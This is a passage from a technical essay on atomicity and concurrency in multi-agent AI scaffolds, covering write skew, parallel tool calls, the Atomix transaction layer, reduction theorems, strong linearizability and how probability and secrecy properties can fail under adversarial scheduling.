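
In another pattern, an agent copies the shared state, works on its private copy and merges the result. The work consists of both-movers, but copying and merging access shared state. Whether the pattern passes depends on what the merge checks. Many merge tools check only for overlapping changes, so they miss concurrent changes to data that the agent read but did not edit.

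Suppose a travel budget and an equipment budget are in separate files, and together they must not exceed 100. Two agents each copy both files when each budget is 40. Both agents see that 20 is left, so agent A adds 20 to travel while agent B adds 20 to equipment.

| | Travel | Equipment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original files | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Agent A's copy | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Agent B's copy | 40 | 60 | 100 |
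| After merging | 60 | 60 | 120 |

Both copies stay within the limit, and they merge without conflict because the agents changed different files. If the agents had taken turns, the second would have seen a total of 100 and added nothing. This is write skew, the anomaly in Sterling's spending example. In write skew, two transactions read overlapping data and write to different items, and each write invalidates what the other read.

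Write skew can occur even when each agent has a consistent snapshot, as both agents did here. Khan argues more generally that the values an agent read must also stay unchanged until it commits.

Yang and colleagues describe a similar problem in code. Agent A reads `utils.py` and writes `main.py`, which uses the function `f_A`. While A's model is working, agent B renames the function to `func_A`. Each agent's work is correct by itself, but the program stops with an import error. In their example the agents share a repository, but separate copies wouldn't help, because the agents edit different files, so the merge would report no conflict.

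The pattern passes if the merge rejects any work based on data that has since changed, because copying is then a right mover. A less strict repair is to test the merged files and publish them only if no other merge has happened in the meantime. For the budget, the test would add up the amounts in the two files. This repair protects only the properties that the tests cover.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets agents work in separate copies of a project or on different files in the same copy. Subagents and separate sessions can each use their own worktree, a separate working folder for the same project. Anthropic recommends worktrees when tasks involve the same files. Claude Code also has agent teams, whose members share a task list and can message each other. Teams don't give each member a worktree, so Anthropic tells developers to assign each member a different set of files. Anthropic's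 *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* described teams as experimental in April 2026, when they were off by default.

Assigning files to agents prevents lost updates but not the import error, because the two agents in that example already edit different files.

### Several tool calls from one response

A model can request several tools in one response, and many scaffolds run them at the same time. According to Strands Agents, another framework, the total wait is then the running time of the slowest tool instead of the sum of all the running times.

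The rules of Gangamreddypalli and colleagues don't allow parallel code in an atomic block unless we can first replace it with a sequence. We can do this for tools that search frozen files, but not for tools whose effects must happen in a particular order.

Khan found a failure of this kind in ToolNode, the part of LangGraph that runs tools. LangChain says its standard agents use ToolNode internally. Khan gave models a task with five tools that create a database, update its structure, load reference data, build a search index and turn on live traffic. ToolNode started all the requested tools together, and each took effect when it finished. When the last tool in the list was the fastest, the test sent live traffic to a database that did not exist yet.

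| Model | Responses with several requests | Responses whose effects were out of order |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 30 of 30 | 22 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 of 30 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 30 | 0 |

GPT-4o-mini requested all five tools in 18 responses, and the effects were out of order every time. It requested two tools in the other 12, and the effects were out of order in four of those. Claude requested one tool at a time, which avoided the problem. A developer can't rely on that, because a different model or a new version may behave differently.

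The conversation history didn't show the error, because ToolNode returned the results in the requested order in all 33 responses with several tool requests, even though the effects had happened in a different order in 24 of them. When the delays were equal, the effects happened in the requested order. The tools' effects and delays were simulated, so these rates don't show how often the error occurs in practice.

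Running the tools one at a time in the requested order removed all 24 errors. Restate's integrations with several agent frameworks do this without extra model calls, and Strands Agents offers it as an option for tools that depend on one another's side effects. But a fixed order doesn't make the call atomic, because another agent can still act after the scaffold creates the database and before it loads the data.

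A fixed order is also not enough if a tool needs an earlier tool's output. In *How to specify sequential tool execution*, mhgrove asked how to pass one tool's output to the next. The model writes all the requests in a response before any tool runs, so it can't include that output. Someone suggested a setting that makes the model request one tool at a time. This works because the scaffold calls the model again after each tool, but other agents can act between those calls.

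### Acting before the reply is complete

A scaffold that streams the reply can run a tool as soon as the request for it is complete, while the model is still generating the rest. Suppose the model asks to delete a folder and then to message everyone who used it. The scaffold deletes the folder immediately, but the connection breaks before the message request arrives. The call has taken effect, but the scaffold can't finish it without the model, so the call violates the completion condition.

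Even if the connection holds, the deletion and the message are two non-movers, so other agents can act between them. Waiting for the whole reply removes the dependence on the model but doesn't combine the two actions into one. Starting the tool before the reply finishes is harmless if the tool only does private work, such as loading a frozen file.

### Speculative branches

Some agents try several plans at once and keep the best, or start the next step before anyone has approved the current one. In the atomic version, the agent chooses a plan and then acts on it. If the real agent sends an email while trying a plan that it later rejects, it has done something the atomic version can't do.

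Khan tested a workflow in which a planner wrote a plan, an executor acted on it, and a supervisor could then withdraw the plan. The test ran 200 sessions with each of three models. The supervisor withdrew the plan in 44.5% of sessions with Llama 3.2, 15.5% with GPT-4o-mini and none with Claude Haiku 4.5, or 120 sessions in total. Without protection, the executor's result remained in all 120. A runtime that tracked which results depended on which plans removed the result every time, but this method works only for results stored inside the system.

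### How Atomix delays effects

Mohammadi and colleagues designed Atomix to keep effects from becoming permanent too early. It sits between the scaffold and the tools, and groups related tool calls into a transaction:

1. While the agent works, Atomix records what each tool reads and what it may change.
2. After all the tool calls have returned, the scaffold seals the transaction, and Atomix rejects any further reads or effects.
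3. Atomix waits until the scaffold confirms that no earlier work on the same resources can still arrive.
4. If nothing the transaction read has changed, Atomix commits it and releases the effects that it held back. Otherwise, it aborts the transaction and tries again.

Atomix handles an effect differently depending on whether it can be undone. It makes a hotel reservation immediately, because the agent needs the hotel's confirmation, and cancels it if the transaction fails. It holds emails and bank transfers until the transaction commits, and meanwhile returns a message that the action is queued. Each speculative branch is a separate transaction, so the scaffold can commit the winner and abort the others.

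The check in step 4 turns the reads into right movers, and a single delayed effect can serve as the commit step. A transaction with several effects may still not be atomic. Atomix releases delayed emails one at a time, so a failure can leave one sent and another unsent. Other people can also see a reservation before the transaction commits, even if Atomix cancels it later.

The researchers tested 500 cases in which the agent's work should not have led to an email, for example because a tool had failed or another branch had won. They compared Atomix with their own versions of other methods.

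| Method | Emails sent by mistake |
|---|---|
| Atomix | 0 |
| Restore a checkpoint and replay | 200 |
| Undo earlier actions after a failure | 400 |
| No protection | 500 |
| Atomix with emails wrongly marked as reversible | 300 |

Two other methods also sent none, but they needed more code for each tool. Every method delivered all 500 emails that should have gone out. In a separate test with up to 16 speculative branches, Atomix sent no emails from losing branches, while methods that protected only the database sent one for each losing branch.

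Atomix also prevented conflicts between agents that shared resources. When four agents tried to cancel or modify the same order, unprotected agents produced about five conflicting changes per run, and Atomix produced none in 100 runs. A lock on the whole workflow was equally safe but made agents wait 112 milliseconds on average. That wait was short because a brief pause simulated the model call.

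Atomix's advantage was smaller in other tests. On τ-bench, a set of simulated customer service tasks, agents with Atomix completed 57% of the tasks cleanly when 30% of tool calls were made to fail, compared with 53% for restoring a checkpoint and at most 7% for the other methods. The difference between the top two was not statistically significant. In a test that combined faults, conflicts and irreversible actions, three other methods were also statistically tied with Atomix, although each had a drawback, such as waiting or rejected work.

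This depends on correct tool descriptions. In 200 trials with descriptions that covered too few resources, 66 conflicting changes got through. The scaffold also has to follow the rules in step 3. When it confirmed too early that previous work was finished, all 200 test transactions committed in the wrong order.

### Sub-agents as tools

A sub-agent may make dozens of model calls before it returns one answer to its parent. We can use Gangamreddypalli and colleagues' method for classifying procedures to check whether the parent can treat all this work as one step. The method combines the classes of a procedure's steps into a single class, and the caller needs only that class.

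| What the sub-agent does | Class | What the parent's call may also contain |
|---|---|---|
| Summarizes text from its prompt | Both-mover | One non-mover, before or after |
| Reads a shared log, and may miss recent entries | Right mover | One non-mover afterwards |
| Publishes one file based on private data | Non-mover | Right movers before and left movers after |
| Reads a shared scratchpad and rewrites it | Doesn't fit the pattern | Nothing, because the call can't be atomic |

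Sub-agents can start other sub-agents, because the method allows recursive procedures. In the researchers' snapshot program, a procedure reads one memory cell and calls itself to read the rest. The recursion terminates because each call has fewer cells left to read. A scaffold can guarantee termination by limiting how deeply sub-agents nest, how many sub-agents each can start, and how many calls each can make.

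Procedures that run after the parent's commit step have to be left movers, so the termination condition applies to them. A turn limit ensures that a sub-agent stops, but not that it gives a useful answer. The parent should therefore call its sub-agents before it acts, for the same reason that inference belongs before the commit step.

In Claude Code, a subagent reports only to the conversation that started it, so other agents can't influence it through messages. It can still affect them through shared files unless it has its own worktree. Members of an agent team message each other directly. A team member that sends a question, waits for the answer and then sends something else breaks the rule that all receiving comes before any sending, so a parent can't treat its work as a single step.

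### Messages that arrive during a call

A user who sends messages while the model is working is another process that changes shared state. The simplest scaffold collects the waiting messages when a call starts and leaves later ones for the next call. Collecting messages is a right mover if the proof allows the scaffold to miss some of them. The call passes if it then runs the model and acts once.

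An agent whose pattern passes can still act on an outdated instruction, as with the flight booked for the old date. It may pay an invoice 20 seconds after the user writes "Don't pay that invoice". To guarantee that the user can stop a payment, the scaffold has to check for new messages and pay in one atomic step.

Yang and colleagues describe the same problem between agents. Agent A announces a plan and B sends a correction, but C starts work on the original plan before receiving the correction.

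The scaffold can also interrupt the model, add the new message and restart inference. This is safe if the call hasn't yet changed anything shared, because we can ignore the abandoned attempt. After the first shared action, a new message should start a new call. Otherwise the call receives input after its commit step, and its remaining actions may depend on a message that didn't exist when the call took effect.

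Messages can also break the format of the conversation. In *Race Condition with Parallel Tool Calls*, a LangGraph user describes agents that message each other while tools are still running. One agent's message ended up between two tool results that belonged together. The user suggests, among other fixes, a reducer that puts each result next to its request. The scaffold could also hold new messages until all the results have arrived.

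### A whole loop as one step

An agent's entire task is not necessarily atomic, even if each of its calls is. A loop of ten calls that each change shared state contains at least ten non-movers, and other agents can act between any two of them. The agent that approved a payment using a balance remembered from an earlier call made the mistake of treating a series of atomic calls as one atomic step.

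Some loops do pass. An agent can make 50 read-only calls and then one that publishes a report, if the proof allows each read to return an outdated value. The reads are then right movers, and publishing is the commit step.

A coding agent with its own copy of a project also passes if it publishes once and the last step rejects its work when anything it read has changed. If the agent downloads the latest version partway through, the final check must cover that download too, or the loop fails. Holding locks for the whole task also works, but it causes the waiting described earlier.

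Mohammadi and colleagues recommend that an Atomix transaction contain the smallest piece of work whose effects must become permanent together. This is usually one phase in which the agent reads, plans and writes, which is longer than a single tool call and much shorter than the whole task.

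## Which proven properties carry over to the real system

Suppose a call has passed the checks, and we have proved a property of the scaffold by treating that call as one atomic step. Whether the property carries over to the real system depends on what kind of property it is. A claim about how runs end carries over easily, but a claim about what people can see during a call, or about how often something happens, may not.

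### Final states

Lipton's theorem guarantees that a program and its reduction have the same final states, so any property that depends only on the final state carries over. For example, if two budget agents each hold the lock from read to write and both models return 60, the real system can only end with 60 paid and 40 left, like the atomic version.

Many agents are meant to run forever, so they reach a final state only if they get stuck. For these agents, the theorem proves only that the real system can get stuck exactly when the atomic version can.

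*Pretending Atomicity* (Lamport and Schneider, 1989) separates two results that Lipton's theorem combines. It proves that partial correctness, meaning that the result is right if the program finishes normally, carries over even without the completion condition. Freedom from deadlock does need that condition. In the paper's example, a program sets x to 0 or 1 and then waits until x is 0. If it picks 1, it waits forever. The atomic version never gets stuck, because an atomic step can execute only if it can finish, so it always picks 0.

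A scaffold has the same problem if its model can reply "approve" or "reject" and the scaffold then waits for "approve". Treating the call and the wait as one atomic step removes every run in which the model replies "reject". The proof should cover every permitted reply, but it now covers only "approve". To avoid this, the scaffold must be able to finish after any permitted reply.

### Safety properties during a call

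Most of the safety properties in agent proofs are invariants, so they have to hold during a call and not only at its end. Lamport and Schneider give the example of a program in which x and y start out equal, and a process sets y to x + 1 and then sets x to y. If the two assignments are treated as a single atomic step, x always equals y. In the real program, x and y differ between the assignments, even if no other process is running.

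Lamport and Schneider derive Doeppner's earlier result that if a condition always holds in the atomic version of a program, it holds in the real program whenever no process is partway through a reduced sequence.

They also prove when the condition holds at every moment. Let Q be the condition, and let the call consist of right movers, a commit step and left movers. Besides the mover pattern, the theorem requires that

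- the right movers can't make Q false,
- if Q is false partway through, the left movers can't end the call with Q true again, and
- if Q is false after the commit step, the call can still finish.

The requirement on left movers is needed because the atomic version includes only the state at the end of the call, so a violation that a left mover repaired would never appear in it. The requirements on right and left movers both hold automatically if only the commit step changes anything Q depends on.

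We can apply this to a budget agent that pays and then updates the recorded balance in a separate step, holding the lock throughout. We treat the payment as the commit step.

- **The total paid is at most 100.** Only the payment changes the total, so this holds at every moment.
- **The recorded balance plus the total paid is 100.** The payment makes this false, and the update makes it true again. We can rely on it only between calls.

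In one of Lamport and Schneider's examples, a producer passes values to a consumer through a buffer of limited size. The property to prove is that the values received so far match the beginning of the input. The producer waits for a free slot, fills it and advances a counter. None of these three steps changes the list of received values, so Lamport and Schneider can combine them into one step and still prove that the property holds at every moment.

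### Virtual variables

Cohen and Lamport describe the difference between the two versions more exactly in their proof, which pairs each moment of the real run with a state of the atomic version. They treat the values in that state as a second copy of the variables, called virtual variables. A call changes its virtual variables all at once, at its commit step.

The table shows the locked budget agent paying 60.

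| Moment | Real balance | Real total paid | Virtual balance | Virtual total paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the call | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| The model has returned 60 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| The scaffold has paid 60 | 100 | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| The scaffold has written 40 | 40 | 60 | 40 | 60 |

Anything we prove about the atomic version is true of the virtual variables. A property carries over unchanged to the real system if every variable it mentions always equals its virtual copy. The total paid always equals its virtual copy, but the balance doesn't, because it is out of date just after the payment. At that moment, the real balance and the total paid add up to 160.

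If the completion condition holds, we can also bound how far the real variables differ from the virtual ones. Only one budget agent can hold the lock at a time, so the recorded balance is either correct or too high by a single payment. Someone who reads the balance without the lock can allow for that possible error.

### What a monitor sees

In Lipton's example, counter a starts at 0 and counter b starts at a positive number N. One process repeatedly subtracts 1 from a and adds 1 to b, and the other does the reverse. Each process waits while the counter it subtracts from is 0.

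If each transfer is atomic, a + b is always N. At least one counter is then positive, so at least one process can continue and the program never deadlocks. In the real program, either process may have taken 1 from one counter without yet adding it to the other, so the sum can be N, N − 1 or N − 2. Lipton's conclusion that the program never deadlocks carries over, but the invariant used to prove it, a + b = N, doesn't.

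Suppose ten documents circulate between a reviewing agent and a revising agent. Let a be the number waiting for review and b the number waiting for revision. Each agent takes a document, spends a minute on a model call, and passes the document on. A monitor that checks whether a + b = 10 will usually get a total of 9 or 8 and may report lost documents, although none are missing.

The monitor can also get a total of 11 if it reads the counters one at a time. If both counters are 5, it may read 5 from a, and then read 6 from b after an agent moves a document from a to b. This can happen even if every transfer is atomic, because the monitor's two reads are not a single atomic step.

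If the monitor acts on what it finds, for example by restoring a "missing" document from a backup, we have to treat it as another process and consider its reads when we classify the agents' steps. The steps that take a document and pass it on may no longer be movers, because moving them past a read would change what the read returns, so the reduction may fail.

One repair is to count the documents in progress too, and to update that count in the same atomic step as a or b. The three counts then always add up to 10, so a monitor that reads them all in one step will find 10. The monitor could instead use Doeppner's result and check only when no call is running. A busy system may never reach such a moment, so the scaffold would have to block new calls while the running ones finish.

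### What progress requires

Lamport and Schneider's theorem doesn't cover liveness properties, which state that something good eventually happens, for example that every waiting agent gets its turn. They explain why with a process that repeatedly takes and releases the same lock. If taking and releasing the lock is treated as one atomic step, the lock is always free when another process checks it. In the real program, the other process may find the lock taken every time and wait forever.

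An agent that holds a lock during inference makes this much more likely. If it takes the lock again immediately after each call, the lock is free only for an instant.

Cohen and Lamport's theorem does cover liveness, but it needs assumptions about fairness. Weak fairness means that if a step remains possible, it eventually happens. Strong fairness means that if a step becomes possible again and again, it eventually happens, even if it is impossible in between. Apart from some technical conditions, their result requires the following:

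- **Calls finish.** After the commit step, the call must actually finish, unless the whole system stops. For safety, it was enough that the call could finish.
- **Calls keep committing.** If the fairness assumption concerns steps inside the calls, and those steps happen infinitely often, then calls must also reach their commit step infinitely often.
- **Fair steps stay possible.** If an agent can take a step in the atomic version, it must also be able to take the corresponding step in the real system.

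The lock example does not meet the last requirement, because a waiting agent can always take the lock in the atomic version but not in the real one. The scaffold can still prevent starvation by giving the lock to whichever agent has waited longest, provided every call ends, which means setting a time limit on inference.

Version checks can break the requirement that calls keep committing, because a slow agent's check may never succeed. *On Strong Observational Refinement and Forward Simulation* (Derrick, Doherty and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which two processes can block each other without changing anything. Each process reads a shared number and then tries to store a larger one. The attempt should fail only if the other process has stored something since the read, but in the implementation the paper considers, a read by the other process also makes it fail. If the two keep taking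 turns to read, neither ever finishes, whereas both would finish if the addition were atomic.

These arguments can show that every call ends and every agent gets a turn, but not that the task gets done, because the model's replies are still arbitrary.

### Why probabilities can change

A proof that allows arbitrary replies doesn't use probabilities, so a change in them doesn't affect it. Other proofs assume, for example, that the model produces unsafe output in at most 1% of calls. Golab, Higham and Woelfel (2014) show in *Linearizable Implementations Do Not Suffice for Randomized Distributed Computation* that such probabilities can change when real operations replace atomic ones, even if the real operations are linearizable.

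The figures depend on the scheduler, which determines which process takes the next step. To be safe, we assume the scheduler that produces the worst result. A strong scheduler can use the outcome of every coin toss immediately. A weak scheduler can't interrupt a process between a coin toss and that process's next access to shared state. An oblivious scheduler fixes the whole schedule in advance.

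In one of Golab and colleagues' examples, a shared variable starts at 1. A writer sets it to 2, tosses a coin that gives 0 or 2, and writes the result. A reader reads the variable once, and the scheduler tries to minimize the value read.

If reads and writes are atomic, the reader gets 1 before the writer starts and 2 between the two writes. After both writes it gets 0 or 2 with equal probability, for an average of 1. Seeing the coin doesn't help the scheduler, because the variable already holds 2 by then. The lowest possible average is therefore 1.

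Suppose the hardware can store only single bits. A linearizable implementation represents the variable with three bits, at positions 0, 1 and 2. The variable's value is the lowest position that holds a 1. To write a value, a process sets the bit at that position to 1, then sets the bits at lower positions to 0. To read, a process goes up from position 0 until it finds a 1, then checks the lower positions again on the way down. It returns the lowest position where it found a 1.

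The scheduler lets the reader go up, then lets the writer do everything, and finally lets the reader go down.

| Step | Bits if the coin gives 0 | Bits if the coin gives 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The reader goes up and finds a 1 in position 1 | 0 1 0 | 0 1 0 |
| The writer writes 2 | 0 0 1 | 0 0 1 |
| The writer writes the coin's result | 1 0 1 | 0 0 1 |
| The reader checks position 0 again | Finds a 1, returns 0 | Finds a 0, returns 1 |

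The average is now 1/2. The scheduler used the same order in both cases, so even an oblivious scheduler can do this.

Each run is linearizable by itself. The read takes effect after both writes if the coin gives 0, and before either of them if it gives 2. The toss therefore determines whether the read comes before or after a write that finished before the toss. With an atomic variable, a scheduler could arrange this only if it had the result of the toss in advance.

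Golab and colleagues' other main example uses a snapshot of several shared numbers. Process r writes 2 and then 0. Process q writes 6, tosses a coin, and then writes 8 or −8. Process p takes the snapshot, and the scheduler orders the steps to make the sum as low as possible.

| Scheduler and snapshot | Lowest average sum |
|---|---|
| Weak scheduler, atomic snapshot | 0 |
| Strong scheduler, atomic snapshot | −1 |
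| Weak scheduler, linearizable snapshot | −2 |

With an atomic snapshot, the strong scheduler waits for the coin flip. If q is about to write 8, the scheduler takes the snapshot immediately, which gives a sum of 6. Otherwise, it waits until q has written −8. With the linearizable version, the weak scheduler delays r's second write until after q has written 8 or −8. If q wrote −8, the scheduler times r's write so that p completes its own reading and gets a sum of −6. If q wrote 8, it times the write so that p uses an earlier snapshot saved by r and gets a sum of 2. The weak scheduler can therefore do more damage here than a strong one could with an atomic snapshot.

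### Strong linearizability

Both examples depend on choosing the order of operations after seeing what happens later. Golab and colleagues rule this out with strong linearizability. *An Impossibility Result on Strong Linearizability in Message-Passing Systems* (2021) explains that strong linearizability requires the order to be fixed "on-line", during the run, while ordinary linearizability allows it to be fixed "off-line", afterwards.

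Formally, there must be a function f that maps every history, and every prefix of a history, to a valid sequential order. If G is a prefix of H, then f(G) must be a prefix of f(H). As the run continues, we can append operations to the order, but we can't insert any earlier or rearrange those already there.

The three-bit variable fails this test. Just before the coin toss, the writer has finished writing 2 and the reader is still running. If the order so far puts the read before the write, the read has to return 1, but it doesn't if the coin gives 0. Otherwise, the read comes after the write and can't return 1, but it does if the coin gives 2.

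Golab and colleagues prove that replacing atomic objects with strongly linearizable ones gives a strong scheduler no additional power, so a probability bound proved against every strong scheduler still holds. Like ordinary linearizability, strong linearizability is local, so developers can check each object separately.

No comparable condition works for weak schedulers. In the proof, n processes each pick one of √n counters at random, add 1 to it and then subtract 1. If the counters are atomic and only slightly more than √n processes are active at once, the average number that a process finds stays below a constant. When the counters are built from simpler operations, a weak scheduler can make this average grow in proportion to √n for some process. Golab and colleagues conclude that algorithms designed for strong schedulers are much easier to repair.

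An object is strongly linearizable if a single lock protects all its operations, or if each operation takes effect at a fixed line of code. A budget ledger that handles one request at a time under a lock therefore qualifies.

Designs that avoid waiting are harder. *Impossibility Results for Strong Linearizability* (Attiya, 2025) reports that reads and writes alone aren't enough to build a strongly linearizable snapshot in which every operation finishes however slow the other processes are, although they are enough for an ordinary linearizable one. Compare-and-swap, which changes a value only if it still equals an expected one, is enough to build any object. It resembles the version check that repairs the budget agent.

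The limits are stricter when machines communicate by messages that may take arbitrarily long. *Impossibility of Strongly-Linearizable Message-Passing Objects via Simulation by Single-Writer Registers* (2021) proves that with three or more clients, no strongly linearizable counter, snapshot or variable with several writers can guarantee progress when clients may stop. *On Register Linearizability and Termination* (2021) notes that ABD, a well-known method for keeping a shared variable on several machines, is not strongly linearizable either. Agents that share state through such a system can't assume it preserves probabilities.

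*Blunting an Adversary Against Randomized Concurrent Programs with Linearizable Implementations* (Attiya, Enea and Welch, 2021) offers a partial remedy. One small program in the paper finishes with probability at least 1/2 if its variables are atomic. If ABD implements the variables instead, a strong scheduler can make the program run forever. Each ABD operation begins with a stage that requests the latest value from the machines and changes nothing. The remedy is to repeat this stage and choose one of the results at random. With two repetitions, the program finishes with probability at least 1/8. More repetitions bring the probability closer to its value with atomic variables.

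### A 1% bound that fails

This hypothetical example shows how the same problem can affect a model's output. Two agents each have a model draft the same public notice. Each draft has a 1% chance of being unsafe, independently of the other. The website publishes the first draft it receives and rejects the other. Each call consists of private inference followed by one atomic attempt to publish, so it fits the mover pattern.

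If each call is atomic, the agent that goes first publishes its draft. The scheduler must choose that agent before any draft exists, so the published notice is unsafe with probability 1%.

In the real system, both models can finish before either agent publishes. A scheduler with access to the drafts can then let an agent with an unsafe draft publish first. In that case, the notice is safe only if every draft is safe, which has probability 0.99² for two agents. The table also gives the results for larger groups.

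| Number of agents | Unsafe notice, atomic calls | Unsafe notice, worst scheduler |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 1% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 1% | 63.4% |

Even without a malicious scheduler, unsafe drafts will usually finish first if they tend to be shorter, perhaps because they leave out warnings. The model still produces unsafe output in 1% of calls, but more than 1% of the outputs the website publishes are unsafe.

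Lipton's theorem still holds, because an unsafe notice is a possible final state in both versions, but it doesn't help. Strong linearizability doesn't help either, even though the call takes effect at a fixed line of code. Golab and colleagues' theorem covers random choices that a program makes between operations. If we treat the whole model call as one operation, the random choice happens inside it, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

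A proof that treats inference and publication as one step assumes that no other process can act between them, which is the restriction on a weak scheduler. A safer proof keeps inference as a separate step and allows a strong scheduler. For two agents, this proof would give a bound of 1.99% from the start.

*Oblivious Probabilistic Outcome Logic* (2026) presents a proof method for schedulers that fix their strategy before any random choice. It argues that schedulers with full knowledge are unrealistically strong, because many real schedulers rely on system data, not on a program's random values. It is harder to assume that scheduling is independent of random values with language models, because the length of a reply is random and affects when the call finishes.

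Developers can restore the 1% bound by choosing, before inference starts, which agent will publish. They can also use a bound that doesn't depend on the order. If each of n drafts is unsafe with probability at most 1%, the probability that any is unsafe is at most n%. For ten agents, this gives 10%, whichever draft the website publishes. This bound holds even if the errors aren't independent, as may happen when agents share a server.

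### Secrecy and other hyperproperties

We can check a safety property one run at a time. To check secrecy, we have to compare runs with different secrets, because we can't tell from a single run whether a public result depends on a secret. Secrecy is a hyperproperty, which means a property of a whole set of runs. Probabilities and averages over all runs are also hyperproperties.

Attiya and Enea (2019), in *Putting Strong Linearizability in Context*, show how a linearizable stack can leak a secret. A stack returns the most recently added item first. Three processes use it:

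- A adds 0 and then removes an item.
- B adds 1 and then removes an item.
- C waits until A and B have added their numbers, adds 2, and then reads a secret that is either 0 or 1.

Suppose A adds its number before B does. With an atomic stack, no scheduler can make the number A removes always equal the secret. If A removes a number before C adds 2, the scheduler's choice can't depend on the secret. If A removes a number after C adds 2, it gets 1 or 2, neither of which matches a secret of 0.

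Attiya and Enea then consider a published stack design in which a removal first records the stack's height and then searches downwards. The scheduler pauses A and B after they record the height but before C adds 2, so both miss the 2. Once C has read the secret, the scheduler lets A continue first if the secret is 1, and B if it is 0. Whichever continues first gets 1, and the other gets 0. A's number now always equals the secret, although each run is linearizable.

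An agent system could leak information in a similar way if one agent's confidential work affects the timing of other agents' calls, for example by using up a shared quota. A secrecy proof that treats those calls as atomic may miss the leak.

The link between linearizability and refinement described earlier matches individual runs. Attiya and Enea define a stronger version that matches whole sets of runs. For every scheduler that a program could run under with the real object, some scheduler with the simpler object must produce exactly the same set of observable runs. They prove that this condition preserves all hyperproperties, and show that it is equivalent to strong linearizability when the simpler object is atomic.

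They also show how to prove it, by matching each step of the real object with steps of the simpler one without looking ahead in the run. Derrick and colleagues later found that this method is not enough for runs that never end. Their example with the two processes that keep reading passes the test, yet neither process finishes. They fix the method by also requiring that the real object can't take internal steps forever while the simpler one does nothing.

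Like Golab and colleagues, Attiya and Enea assume that random choices belong to the program that uses the object. To apply their result to agents, we therefore have to treat the model's sampling as part of the scaffold, and only the shared ledger, files or messages as the object.

If no strongly linearizable version is available, Attiya and Enea suggest comparing the real object with a simpler one that isn't fully atomic. For a snapshot made by reading everything repeatedly, the simpler object takes several instantaneous snapshots and returns any one of them. A scheduler can still influence which one it returns, so hyperproperties proved with this object carry over to the real one. Developers of a scaffold that collects its files this way could model it with the same kind of object, and they would have to prove secrecy for every snapshot the call might return.
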